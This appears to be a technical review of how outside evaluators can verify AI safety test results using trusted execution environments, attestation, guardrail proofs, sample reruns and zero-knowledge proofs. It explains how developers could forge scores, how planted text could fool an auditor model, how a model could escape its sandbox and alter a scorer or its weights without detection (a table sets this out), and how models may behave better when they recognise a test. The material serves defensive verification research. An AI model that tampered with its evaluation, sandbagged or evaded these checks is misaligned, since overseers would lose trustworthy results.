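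A host with a stolen attestation key can run the altered scorer on an ordinary server and sign a report that lists the genuine harness's measurements, without breaking into the protected machine. The evaluator would see the right launch measurement, current firmware and its own nonce, followed by a count of 20 instead of 40. Chuang and colleagues did much the same with existing software. They ran a language-model application without protection, and it passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks using a GPU report from a different computer.

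The stolen key can come from a chip outside the host's own servers, unless the evaluator accepts only specific chips. Hess and colleagues found that keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. These keys came from an older, low-cost attack that disturbs the chip's power supply. Researchers had published such attacks for Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors but not for Zen 4, so the auditors advised Meta to use Zen 4 or later.

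### When the attacker owns the server

Intel and AMD rely on the company that houses the server to protect it physically. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix.

This makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer, such as a bank that worries about hackers or a single corrupt administrator. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and little reason to attack a customer it wants to keep. But if an AI developer tests its model in its own data centre, the developer is the possible attacker, and it benefits directly from a count of 20. It also employs the guards, so it can open servers without arousing suspicion, practise on identical machines and take as long as it likes.

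Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only chips known to be in one. Either measure would help the evaluator if the developer rents servers from an independent cloud company, but would help much less if the developer owns the facility, because a list of approved chips identifies the machines without showing whether the owner has tampered with them.

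Seals and inspections could fill part of this gap. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to lock its servers in enclosures, have outsiders inspect new hardware, and apply numbered tamper-evident seals. Opening an enclosure should cut the power, erasing the keys that identify the server. They also suggested that connection certificates expire after about an hour, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. An evaluator could ask for the same measures but would need to visit the site, which remote attestation was meant to avoid.

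Physical attacks are difficult even with cheap equipment, because they take specialised skill and the developer would need several employees to keep the secret. A developer that only wants a better score may find it easier to train on questions similar to those in the test. Physical attacks matter most when failing a test would have serious consequences for the developer, such as blocking the release of a major model.

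### Whether to trust the chip makers

Attestation also relies on the companies that certify the keys. Anyone who controls a maker's root signing key could certify a chip that doesn't exist and produce any report they wanted. Closed firmware adds to the risk because outsiders can't easily check what it does. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed that AMD's check on *microcode*, the low-level instructions inside a processor, used an insecure hash, so an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

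For a commercial audit, this trust is probably tolerable. A chip maker would gain little from helping one developer pass the 500-question test, and exposure could destroy its confidential-computing business. The fraud would also require two companies to cooperate and would leave evidence that a court could demand. But chip makers are not entirely neutral. AI developers are among NVIDIA's largest customers, and some developers design their own chips, so they would not need a second company's cooperation.

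The argument mostly fails between states, because neither side could count on lawsuits or lost customers to deter cheating. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and a rival government would have to assume that the US government could secretly compel them to sign false evidence. If the United States relied on these chips in another country, that country's laboratories could spend months extracting a key from a single processor.

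Open hardware roots of trust address part of the problem. They are published designs for the component that protects a chip's keys and signs its measurements. Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched OpenTitan with other partners in 2019, mainly as a design for a separate security chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, a block that chip makers can build into larger processors, including GPUs.

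Anyone can look for flaws or backdoors in an open root-of-trust design, but a published design doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. Chips have no equivalent of a reproducible build, so inspectors would have to examine samples under a microscope, which usually destroys them, and infer whether the remaining chips match the design. An open root of trust also wouldn't fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, because a different part of the processor handles that encryption.

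Someone also has to put a secret into each chip. Caliptra lets the owner add random values after delivery, so anyone who copied the factory secret can't derive all the keys. This protects an owner who distrusts the factory, but in an evaluation the owner is the host. Two states would need to oversee this step together, choose random samples for inspection and seal the finished servers.

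## Evaluations and safety tools run inside trusted execution environments

Since 2024, several teams have put a harness, a model or a safety filter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and shown that it runs. The systems differ mainly in how much they run inside the TEE. Attestation covers a scorer or a filter only if that component runs inside the TEE and is measured there. In some of these systems, an important part ran outside the TEE or contained code that the evaluator could not inspect.

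### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol, Attestable Audits, for a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other. An optional stage compresses the model, another tests it, and a later one lets the public use it.

At the start of every stage, a TEE boots from a public image, creates a temporary key pair, and publishes an attestation report with the image's measurement and the new public key. The other parties check the report and encrypt whatever they send so that only this TEE can read it.

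In the compression stage, the developer uploads its model M, and the TEE produces a smaller version, M_q, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The TEE hashes both models and publishes a signed statement that links the two hashes, so outsiders can accept M_q as a version of M without seeing either.

The test then works like this:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset. In the running example, these are the scorer and the 500 questions.
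2. The developer uploads M_q and the evaluator uploads the audit code and dataset, each encrypted with a separate key.
3. The TEE decrypts everything, places the model and the audit code in a sandbox, and runs the test.
4. The audit code returns a single combined result R, here the number of harmful answers.
5. The TEE hashes the model, and hashes the audit code together with the dataset. It then requests an attestation report that binds both hashes to R.
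6. The TEE publishes R and the report in a transparency log and shuts down.

If the host runs this test with its own altered scorer, the report contains the wrong hash for the audit code. The launch measurement of the image is still correct, because the audit code arrives after launch. A verifier therefore has to check both the launch measurement and the hashes inside the report.

The public stage guards against a developer testing a cautious model and releasing a different one. The TEE downloads the earlier log entries, includes them in its first report, and won't run a model whose hash doesn't match. For each prompt, it returns the answer with a new report that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R. A user who gets a dangerous answer can take that report to a regulator as proof of which model produced the answer. This only helps users whose requests go to such a TEE and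 whose software checks the reports.

### Details that an implementation has to get right

The most important step for detecting a changed score is binding R to the hashes of the model and the audit. Schnabl and colleagues describe this step in their text, but in their pseudocode the signature covers only the hashes. If someone implemented the pseudocode literally, the TEE would publish R unsigned, and a host that controlled the connection to the log could change a score of 40 to 20. The omission is probably a slip, since the same listing also uses the developer's key in a line that needs the evaluator's.

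The pseudocode also computes the hashes after the test has run. Unless the sandbox works on copies of the files, code in the sandbox could alter a file during the test and restore it before the TEE computes the hash.

A bigger problem for agent tests is that the model and the audit code share one sandbox. The sandbox protects the TEE's own logic from both, but it doesn't protect the scorer from the model. This hardly matters for plain questions and answers. But if some of the 500 questions let the model run code, the model could tamper with the scorer (alteration E), and the TEE would sign the false result. To prevent this, the scorer would need its own sandbox.

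The compression stage lets a developer test the compressed model, M_q, and release the full model, M, on the grounds that M_q approximates M. The two were close on toxicity, with the compressed model giving toxic answers to 2.4 percent of prompts and the full model to 2.6 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent and the full model 58.9 percent, partly because the two set-ups also handled different lengths of text. A gap like this matters in tests for dangerous knowledge, because the compressed model could score below a limit that the full model would exceed.

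### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic content. They compared the enclave with two ordinary servers and a GPU.

| Set-up | Dollars per hour | Tokens per second | Dollars per 100,000 tokens |
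|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 0.38 | 1.84 | 5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 0.19 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 0.38 | 3.54 | 3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 0.89 | 202 | 0.12 |

The enclave itself slowed the model by about 10 percent but cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary server, because Nitro needed a larger machine to provide the same four cores.

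The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure appears to leave out the enclave, because the price without it, $2.61, is about 21.7 times the GPU's $0.12. The enclave's price is about 48 times the GPU's.

The test would still cost little. If the 500 answers averaged 200 tokens each, it would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. Speed and memory are more serious limits, and they rule out large models. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to a factor of about five. That now looks pessimistic, since the measurements described earlier found an overhead of only a few percent on protected GPUs.

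They also suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can later choose which report to trust. If the results must all match, a host has to break every TEE to forge a score, but only one to steal the questions or the weights. With three TEEs that each have an independent 10 percent chance of being broken, the chance of a forged score falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance of a leak rises to 27 percent. The real chances are not independent, since TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD. Because a model's answers vary, the parties would also need to agree in advance how close scores such as 40, 38 and 43 have to be to count as a match.

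### From public test data to a proprietary model

The first trial with a government evaluator took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic to test GPT-2, an open model from 2019 that stood in for Anthropic's own, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The test ran on an H100 GPU in protected mode. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial gave useful feedback on security and ease of use, but did not show two organisations protecting confidential assets.

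A pilot announced on 27 August 2026 involved real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which Google would not see the questions and the evaluators would not see the weights. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, had its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

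The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one protected H100. OpenMined's program PySyft coordinated the two sides. The general procedure that Trask and colleagues set out has these steps:

1. One party starts the protected machine and pays for it. It gains no special power over the machine except the ability to switch it off.
2. Each party requests a signed report on the software inside.
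3. If necessary, each party supplies a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.
4. Both upload their private data and code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, and the machine runs it only after both have approved.
6. The machine releases the result to one party or to both, as they have agreed.

Sending results only to the evaluator also stops the host from repeating the test until it sees a score it likes.

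The procedure lets the evaluator's scoring code run inside the machine, but AVERI instead encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff judge them. In the running example, Google could not alter the scorer under AVERI's approach, because the scorer would never be on Google's machine. Google could affect the count only by changing what the model received or returned.

Trask and colleagues don't publish the scores, so the pilot gives no evidence about how safe the model is. They cite a 2023 NVIDIA article for a computing overhead of less than 5 percent and didn't measure it themselves. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now delay this kind of evaluation more than the hardware does.

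### How much the pilot relied on Google

The design lets each party hide parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the machine. Since a model consists mostly of standard mathematical operations from open-source libraries, a developer could in principle hide how its model combines them while proving that the model can't leak the test questions.

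This wasn't feasible for Gemini because rewriting its software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and some of the code did not go through the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Even a complete check of this kind would protect the secrecy of the questions better than the accuracy of the score. A list of approved functions can exclude network access, but it has to include addition and multiplication, which a developer can use to make a model more cautious. Suppose the hidden serving code adds a line urging caution to every prompt, which lowers the number of harmful answers from 40 to 20. The code sends nothing out of the machine, and its measurement is the same every time. AVERI's staff would correctly count 20 harmful answers, even if the public version lacks that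 line and would give 40. The evaluator needs either evidence that the public gets the same serving code or permission to read the code.

Google publishes the source code and reference values for the operating system inside the machine, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical copy. An evaluator can confirm that the machine is running a version Google has published, but can't independently confirm that this version was built from the published source.

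Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Elsewhere in their paper, Trask and colleagues say that participants should each verify the report themselves rather than rely on a central service. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the operating system and checked the evidence. The paper's main argument for TEEs is that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, but Google's verification service could give a false verdict without Intel's help. An evaluator could fix this by obtaining Intel's signed evidence and checking it on its own computer.

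Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose all three gaps and plan to work on them. Isaac and colleagues, writing for a general audience, say that cryptography can verify that both sides' data stays private, but do not mention how much the evaluators still had to take on trust.

Even if Google closed these gaps, evaluators would still have to trust the chip's firmware to some extent. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because the firmware, though closed, is identical for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one evaluation. This argument is sound for firmware but doesn't cover physical tampering, which can target a single server. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance.

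### Would tampering stop the machine?

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a more capable model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox during a future test, the enclave's hash would no longer match, which would reveal the attempt and halt the machine immediately.

The paper itself gives a reason to doubt this. It warns earlier that an administrator who can log in to a badly configured enclave could change the code after the enclave has sent its signed hash. A model with the same access could do the same. The hash would not reveal the change, because it describes what the machine loaded and is not recomputed when memory changes.

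Suppose the model escapes from its sandbox after the evaluator has approved the machine's report. What happens next depends on what it changes.

| What the model changes | Effect on later reports | Does the test stop? |
|---|---|---|
| A file on a disk that dm-verity protects | None, because the model can't make a valid change | Possibly, if a damaged block causes an error |
| The scorer's file on a writable disk | IMA can record a new hash when the harness next loads the file | Only if someone requests a new report and acts on it |
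| The running scorer in memory | None | No |
| The weights in the GPU's memory | None | No |
| Sandbox settings held in memory | None | No |

The memory protection in TDX and SEV-SNP wouldn't help, because it detects only changes from outside the virtual machine.

An evaluator could build part of what Trask and colleagues imagine. For example, the harness could require a key that expires every five minutes, and the key service could renew it only after receiving a fresh report with the right measurements. A change that showed up in the measurements would then end the test within five minutes. The changes in the last three rows of the table would still go undetected, so the model's code should still run in a separate virtual machine.

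### Looking inside the model

All the tests so far judge a model by its answers. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so even an untampered scorer could correctly count 20 harmful answers from a model that would give 40 in normal use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

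The evaluator would mainly want the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. The evaluator might record them, or change them during a run (*steering*) to see how the answers change.

Developers have good reason to be careful with activations, because an evaluator with unlimited access to them could copy parts of the model without opening the weights file. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of d numbers x by a table of weights W to produce y = Wx. Anyone who records x and y for d sufficiently different inputs can solve for W exactly.

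*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a way to grant this access without handing over the weights. The model runs in a TEE, and the evaluator sends requests through a standard interface that provides useful signals but not raw parameters. A controlled exit limits what leaves the machine. If the evaluator needs only one number per question, such as a score for how strongly the model seems to recognise a test, 500 questions produce about 2 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

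Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where both Tlaie and Farrell have worked on such evaluations, has tried part of this on a large model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the trial and was written for Tinfoil, the company whose platform hosted it. The trial ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 GPUs. An open-source tool from AISI called vllm-lens copied out the activations using *hooks*, small pieces of Python that run as the model finishes each layer.

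Protection added 33 to 38 percent to the running time, with the lower figure for GLM-5.1. The hooks account for little of this. A GPU normally records the long series of operations for each token once and then replays it with a single instruction. Replaying skips the Python code, so vllm-lens has to turn replay off, and the main processor then sends every operation separately over the encrypted link.

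| Set-up | Time without protection | Time with protection | Added by protection | Added for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Replay off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| Replay off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The percentages understate the slowdown an evaluator would notice, because turning off replay already makes the model about 3.5 times slower without any protection. If the 500-question test took an hour in a normal unprotected run, it would take nearly five hours in a protected run with hooks, and protection would account for a little over one of those hours. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers that have hooks, which would reduce both slowdowns.

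The trial measured speed and had no secrets to protect, since GLM-5.1's weights are public. The H200 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which does not encrypt the fast link between GPUs, so an evaluator who distrusts the host should ask how the eight GPUs exchanged data.

A host could also alter the hooks so that they return activations from a harmless conversation while the model's answers remain genuine. The manifest therefore has to cover the hook code, the serving software that calls it and the setting that turns off replay.

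### Audits that involve several parties

A realistic audit may involve parties besides the developer and the evaluator. A third company may have written the judging model, and a regulator may want to check the result without seeing anyone's data. According to *Cove*, a framework presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, earlier projects built a custom protocol for each combination of parties and had to re-establish the chain of trust each time. *Cove* instead breaks an audit into attested stages that people can reuse and combine.

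Attestable Audits shows why the stages fit together. Each stage publishes hashes of what went in and what came out:

H(M) → H(M_q) → R

A regulator first checks that an approved image produced each report. It then checks that the hash of the model leaving the compression stage matches the hash of the model entering the test. If both checks pass, the regulator knows that R belongs to a compressed version of M, even if different parties ran the two stages on different machines. Adding a stage, such as one that runs another company's judging model, requires one more pair of matching hashes. This conclusion depends on every report being genuine. A host that uses a stolen key to forge the compression stage's report can substitute a more cautious model at that stage, and the later stages will then test the wrong model.

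*Cove* describes three uses, in order of increasing complexity: answers from a model with attested capabilities, confidential benchmarks, and capability checks between two parties. Its open-source implementation, which runs on Intel TDX, has run a confidential benchmark from start to finish.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

A filter is harder to attest than an evaluation because it has to work on every request for as long as people use the model. A developer could advertise a well-known filter and then switch it off to save time. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users check whether the filter is running. The paper uses *guardrail* to mean a filter that inspects an AI agent's inputs, outputs and sometimes its tool use.

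1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program and starts both in a TEE, which measures them.
2. The developer loads its private agent into the TEE afterwards. Nobody measures the agent, so its design stays secret.
3. The wrapper passes every input, tool request and output through the guardrail.
4. For input x and response r, the wrapper requests an attestation report that contains H(x, r).
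5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published code, and recomputes H(x, r) from the conversation.

Jin and colleagues ran a guardrail with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the attestation report in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks caught every change. These trials confirm that the software calls the hash and signature functions correctly, but they did not include attacks on a running guardrail or on the enclave.

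Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower. Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking one took about five milliseconds. The enclave cost 18.5 times as much as the cheapest server that could run the agent, but the prices were $0.192 and $0.0104 an hour, or roughly $140 and $8 a month.

### Why a filter that ran may not have worked

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tested was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On their test data, it recognised 54 percent of the unsafe items, and 59 percent of the items it marked unsafe were unsafe. At that rate, it would block about 22 of the 40 harmful answers in the running example and let the other 18 through, each with a valid report.

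Because the guardrail has to be open source, a dishonest developer can search for its errors instead of relying on chance. The developer can run a private copy, try thousands of phrasings, and build an agent that uses the ones the guardrail misses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while showing them genuine proofs.

The unmeasured agent may also attack the guardrail from inside the enclave. If it can run commands there, it might change the wrapper in memory, and later reports would look the same. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text, such as instructions to the agent, and no executable code. This removes the easiest route of attack but also excludes agents that need their own software.

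Part of the guardrail may run outside the TEE. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, and the enclave sent it text over the internet. The attestation report therefore shows that the wrapper queried a particular service, but not which model produced the verdict. Running the classifier in the same enclave, or attesting the second machine, would solve this problem but add overhead.

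Jin and colleagues' chat version also leaves the question out of the signed hash. The report then covers only H(r), the hash of the response, so someone could take a short answer such as "Yes, that is safe" from a harmless conversation and present it, with its genuine report, as the reply to a dangerous question. Including the question, x, in the hash prevents this.

Finally, a proof covers only the response it comes with. In the chat version, the agent offers a report when it judges a question important enough or when the user asks for one. A developer could run a second agent with no guardrail and use it for everyone who doesn't ask for a report. Users are protected only if their software rejects every response that lacks a valid report.

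### An auditor model inside the enclave

Proof of guardrail gives an outsider evidence about single responses, but a regulator may want to know how a filter has performed over months. Checking this requires private conversations that the developer may not want to reveal. Another proposal is to run an open-weight language model in a TEE as the auditor. The model reads the private records and releases only an agreed answer.

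Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's filter stopped at least 95 percent of dangerous requests last week.

1. The regulator and the developer write a plan that names the auditor model, its exact prompt, the records it may read and the form of the answer. Both sign the plan.
2. The TEE creates a key pair and publishes the public key with an attestation report. The developer uses this key to encrypt each conversation as it stores it, and keeps no readable copy.
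3. The regulator submits its question, and the TEE checks that the plan allows it.
4. The auditor model reads the decrypted records inside the TEE and reaches its verdicts.
5. An ordinary program adds up the verdicts and releases "yes" or "no".

An ordinary program controls the output, so the limit on what leaves the TEE holds even if the model misbehaves. A weekly yes-or-no answer, for example, reveals at most 52 bits a year, whatever the conversations contain.

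The answer depends on the auditor model, and attestation can show only which model ran and with which prompt. If a harmful conversation contains text that causes the auditor to mark it harmless, the TEE will sign the wrong answer. The developer can test such text in advance on its own copy of the model, as it can with an open-source guardrail. One defence is to list several approved models in the plan and have the TEE choose one at random. If planted text works on two of five models, it succeeds 40 percent of the time. Each side can also put a secret filter in front of the auditor to look for planted text, as long as the filter can only read the data and return a very short verdict.

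An auditor model will also raise false alarms. The developer could appeal by submitting more context or a second question, which the TEE would evaluate under the same signed rules. A public record of every appeal, including failed ones, would show if a developer kept making small changes until the alarm went away.

The hardest problem is that records may be missing. The auditor model can read only what the developer gives it, so the developer could route some traffic around the filter and never store those conversations. The signed answer would then be correct only for the conversations the model received. Human auditors with wider access could visit regularly to check that all traffic still passes through the system.

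A public prototype runs such plans from start to finish in a confidential virtual machine. It is only a demonstration, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a motive to cheat has yet tried to break it.

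## Rerunning samples and testing the scorer with known answers

Hashes, monitors and attestation reports check the code that produces a score, but an evaluator can also check the results. If 20 of the 500 verdicts are wrong, a second scorer or a second run of the model can expose them, however the host changed them and even if every check on the code passed.

### Planting transcripts with known verdicts

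In a *known-answer test*, the evaluator mixes transcripts whose correct verdicts it already knows with the real ones. If an altered scorer marks a random half of all harmful answers as harmless, c planted harmful transcripts will all get correct verdicts with probability 0.5ᶜ. Five planted transcripts would therefore expose this scorer 97 percent of the time. The evaluator should run the genuine scorer on the planted transcripts first and keep only clear cases, because a scorer that uses a language model as a judge can get borderline answers wrong without any tampering.

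If the answers can leave the host's machine, scoring all 500 again elsewhere is simpler and more thorough than planting known answers. Planting is useful when the answers have to stay, for instance because they contain dangerous instructions.

The test misses the tampering if the altered scorer can distinguish the planted transcripts from real ones. The host may have seen the same transcripts in an earlier test, or the planted ones may use questions from outside the 500, imitate the model's style badly, or lack the timing data that real transcripts have. A careful evaluator can fix all of these problems. But the host also runs the model, so it can record every answer the model gives and have the altered scorer apply the genuine rule to any answer not on record.

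*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing commercial model services, assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's. This assumption is realistic when the auditor can pose as a customer, but a planted transcript skips the model and is easier to spot. Known-answer tests therefore work better for a safety filter, since the evaluator can send known dangerous requests from ordinary accounts and count how many get through. For a scorer on the host's machine, they mainly catch mistakes and crude changes.

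### How many answers to rerun

The evaluator can pick questions at random and repeat their evaluation on a second machine. Rescoring the saved answers is enough unless the host replaced them before the harness saved them. In that case, the evaluator also has to rerun the model.

If the host altered a fraction f of the results and the evaluator reruns k of them, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

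1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In the running example, f is 20/500, or 4 percent, and 74 reruns give a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of those 20 questions. The formula allows the same question to be drawn more than once. Drawing each question at most once takes slightly fewer reruns.

A host that knows the limit would alter only as many verdicts as it needs. If the model passes with at most 25 harmful answers, the numbers look like this:

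| True count → reported count | Altered share | Reruns for 95%, by the formula | Reruns for 95%, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 → 20 | 4% | 74 | 69 |
| 40 → 25 | 3% | 99 | 90 |
| 30 → 25 | 1% | 299 | 225 |
| 26 → 25 | 0.2% | More than 500 | 475 |

Rerunning a sample detects large changes well but works poorly when a model is just over the limit. In that case the evaluator may as well rerun everything.

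The host must commit to its full log, for example by sending the evaluator a hash, before anyone draws the sample. In one version of the system in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the sample depends only on the host's own commitment, so a cheating host can fabricate a result, see which parts the sample would cover, and try again until the sample misses the fabrication. On GPT-2, each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds. The evaluator should therefore supply fresh randomness after the commitment and accept only one commitment per run.

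### What the second machine needs

Rescoring requires only the answers, the genuine scorer and any judging model it uses. Rerunning the model requires the weights, the model settings recorded in the manifest and the random seed. Rerunning an agent test also requires a record of every tool result, because a web page or file may have changed since the original run.

Developers rarely hand over proprietary weights, so the samples have to be rerun somewhere both sides accept, such as a third party's secure site or a TEE. Rerunning them on a second machine that the host administers adds little, because the host could make the same alteration there.

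### Why honest reruns disagree

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two honest runs can give different answers. Using the same random seed removes most of this variation but not all, because computers round as they calculate and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer.

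Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different outputs. Their own method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences:

1. The host generates an answer with a seed that the evaluator knows.
2. The second machine reads the question and the finished answer in one pass. For each position, it computes the model's score ℓ for every possible token. This is several times faster than writing the answer again.
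3. It adds the random noise g that the seed produces, scaled by the temperature T, to get z = ℓ + T·g. The token with the highest z is the one an honest run should have chosen.
4. It subtracts the z of the host's token from that highest z. The gap is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding tipped a close choice, and large if the host's token was a poor fit.
5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

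The evaluator should choose the seed. Otherwise, the host could try several seeds for each question and keep one that produces a refusal.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with false alarms limited to 1 percent of honest batches. The method scored above 0.999 at detecting weights compressed to 4 bits, using at most 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory required roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, the standard version could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model.

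If the evaluator checks 74 answers separately, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest host has a 52 percent chance of facing at least one. The parties should therefore agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm, for example with a second rerun on the same type of GPU as the host's. Missed detections increase the number of reruns needed. If a rerun recognises an altered answer with probability d, the chance of catching the host in k reruns is 1 − (1 − f·d)ᵏ. With d at 80 percent, the evaluator needs 93 reruns instead of 74.

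Other methods compare the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compact fingerprint of them and reports 100 percent accuracy at detecting a different model, prompt or precision, although Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold misses small changes such as compression. Activation methods also have a more basic gap, because a provider can write any text, run it through the genuine model and record matching fingerprints, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains. The host could replace 20 harmful answers with refusals in this way and pass. Token-DiFR should detect the swap, because the refusals would contain tokens the model would not have chosen with that seed, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test replaced answers.

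Exact replay would avoid the need for a threshold. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the sources of variation so that honest reruns are identical bit for bit. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applied exact replay to fine-tuning and reproduced all 2,100 training steps it tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact replay requires the host to use particular software or keep detailed records, which is easier to arrange for one test than for a public service.

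### Recording network traffic and rerunning it later

Rival states may not trust each other's chips at all, which would rule out TEEs. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes instead recording a data centre's network traffic with *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable.

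1. Taps on the links to a group of AI servers hash all the traffic in both directions. They don't interpret it.
2. The hashes go to the verifier, here the evaluator. The host receives the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else leaked out.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each part was.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data.
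5. At least three isolated computers inside the data centre, which the host, the verifier and a third party each supply, rerun the computation. They release a verdict only if they agree.

If a tampered scorer on the monitored servers sends out a count of 20 when the genuine scorer would give 40, a rerun with the genuine scorer would expose the mismatch, because the host has committed to the traffic containing the 20. Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible if the host records its hardware, software, weights and batch sizes, and has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters.

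Cankaya uses the sampling formula in reverse to calculate an upper limit on how much cheating could have gone unnoticed. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the work was false. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

The plan relies heavily on physical access instead of mutually trusted chips. The servers must be able to communicate only through the tapped links. Inspectors would need to monitor the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, the devices they touch and the taps' cabling. Sensors would detect radio or sound signals that could carry data around the taps. Two governments might negotiate this, but an outside evaluator with a contract for one safety test probably could not. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya lists making the taps resistant to attack and sealing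 the servers among the open problems.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs and without trusted hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this to test results:

1. The developer converts its model into a *circuit*, a fixed set of arithmetic steps, and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
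2. For each question x, it runs the model with its secret weights W and gets the answer y.
3. It computes a proof π that the circuit, with weights whose hash is H(W), turns x into y.
4. The evaluator checks each proof and confirms that H(W) is the same every time.

If the host ran the 500-question test this way, the evaluator would receive 500 proven answers and could count the 40 harmful ones on its own computer. If the answers must stay secret, another proof can cover the scoring and reveal only the total, but someone then has to check the scoring code in that proof's circuit. Unlike a TEE, this method doesn't hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model.

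Many provers for large models use the *sumcheck* protocol. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. The prover takes n rounds to reduce a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to a claim about a single value, and must answer a new random challenge in each round. A false total almost always leads to a contradiction.

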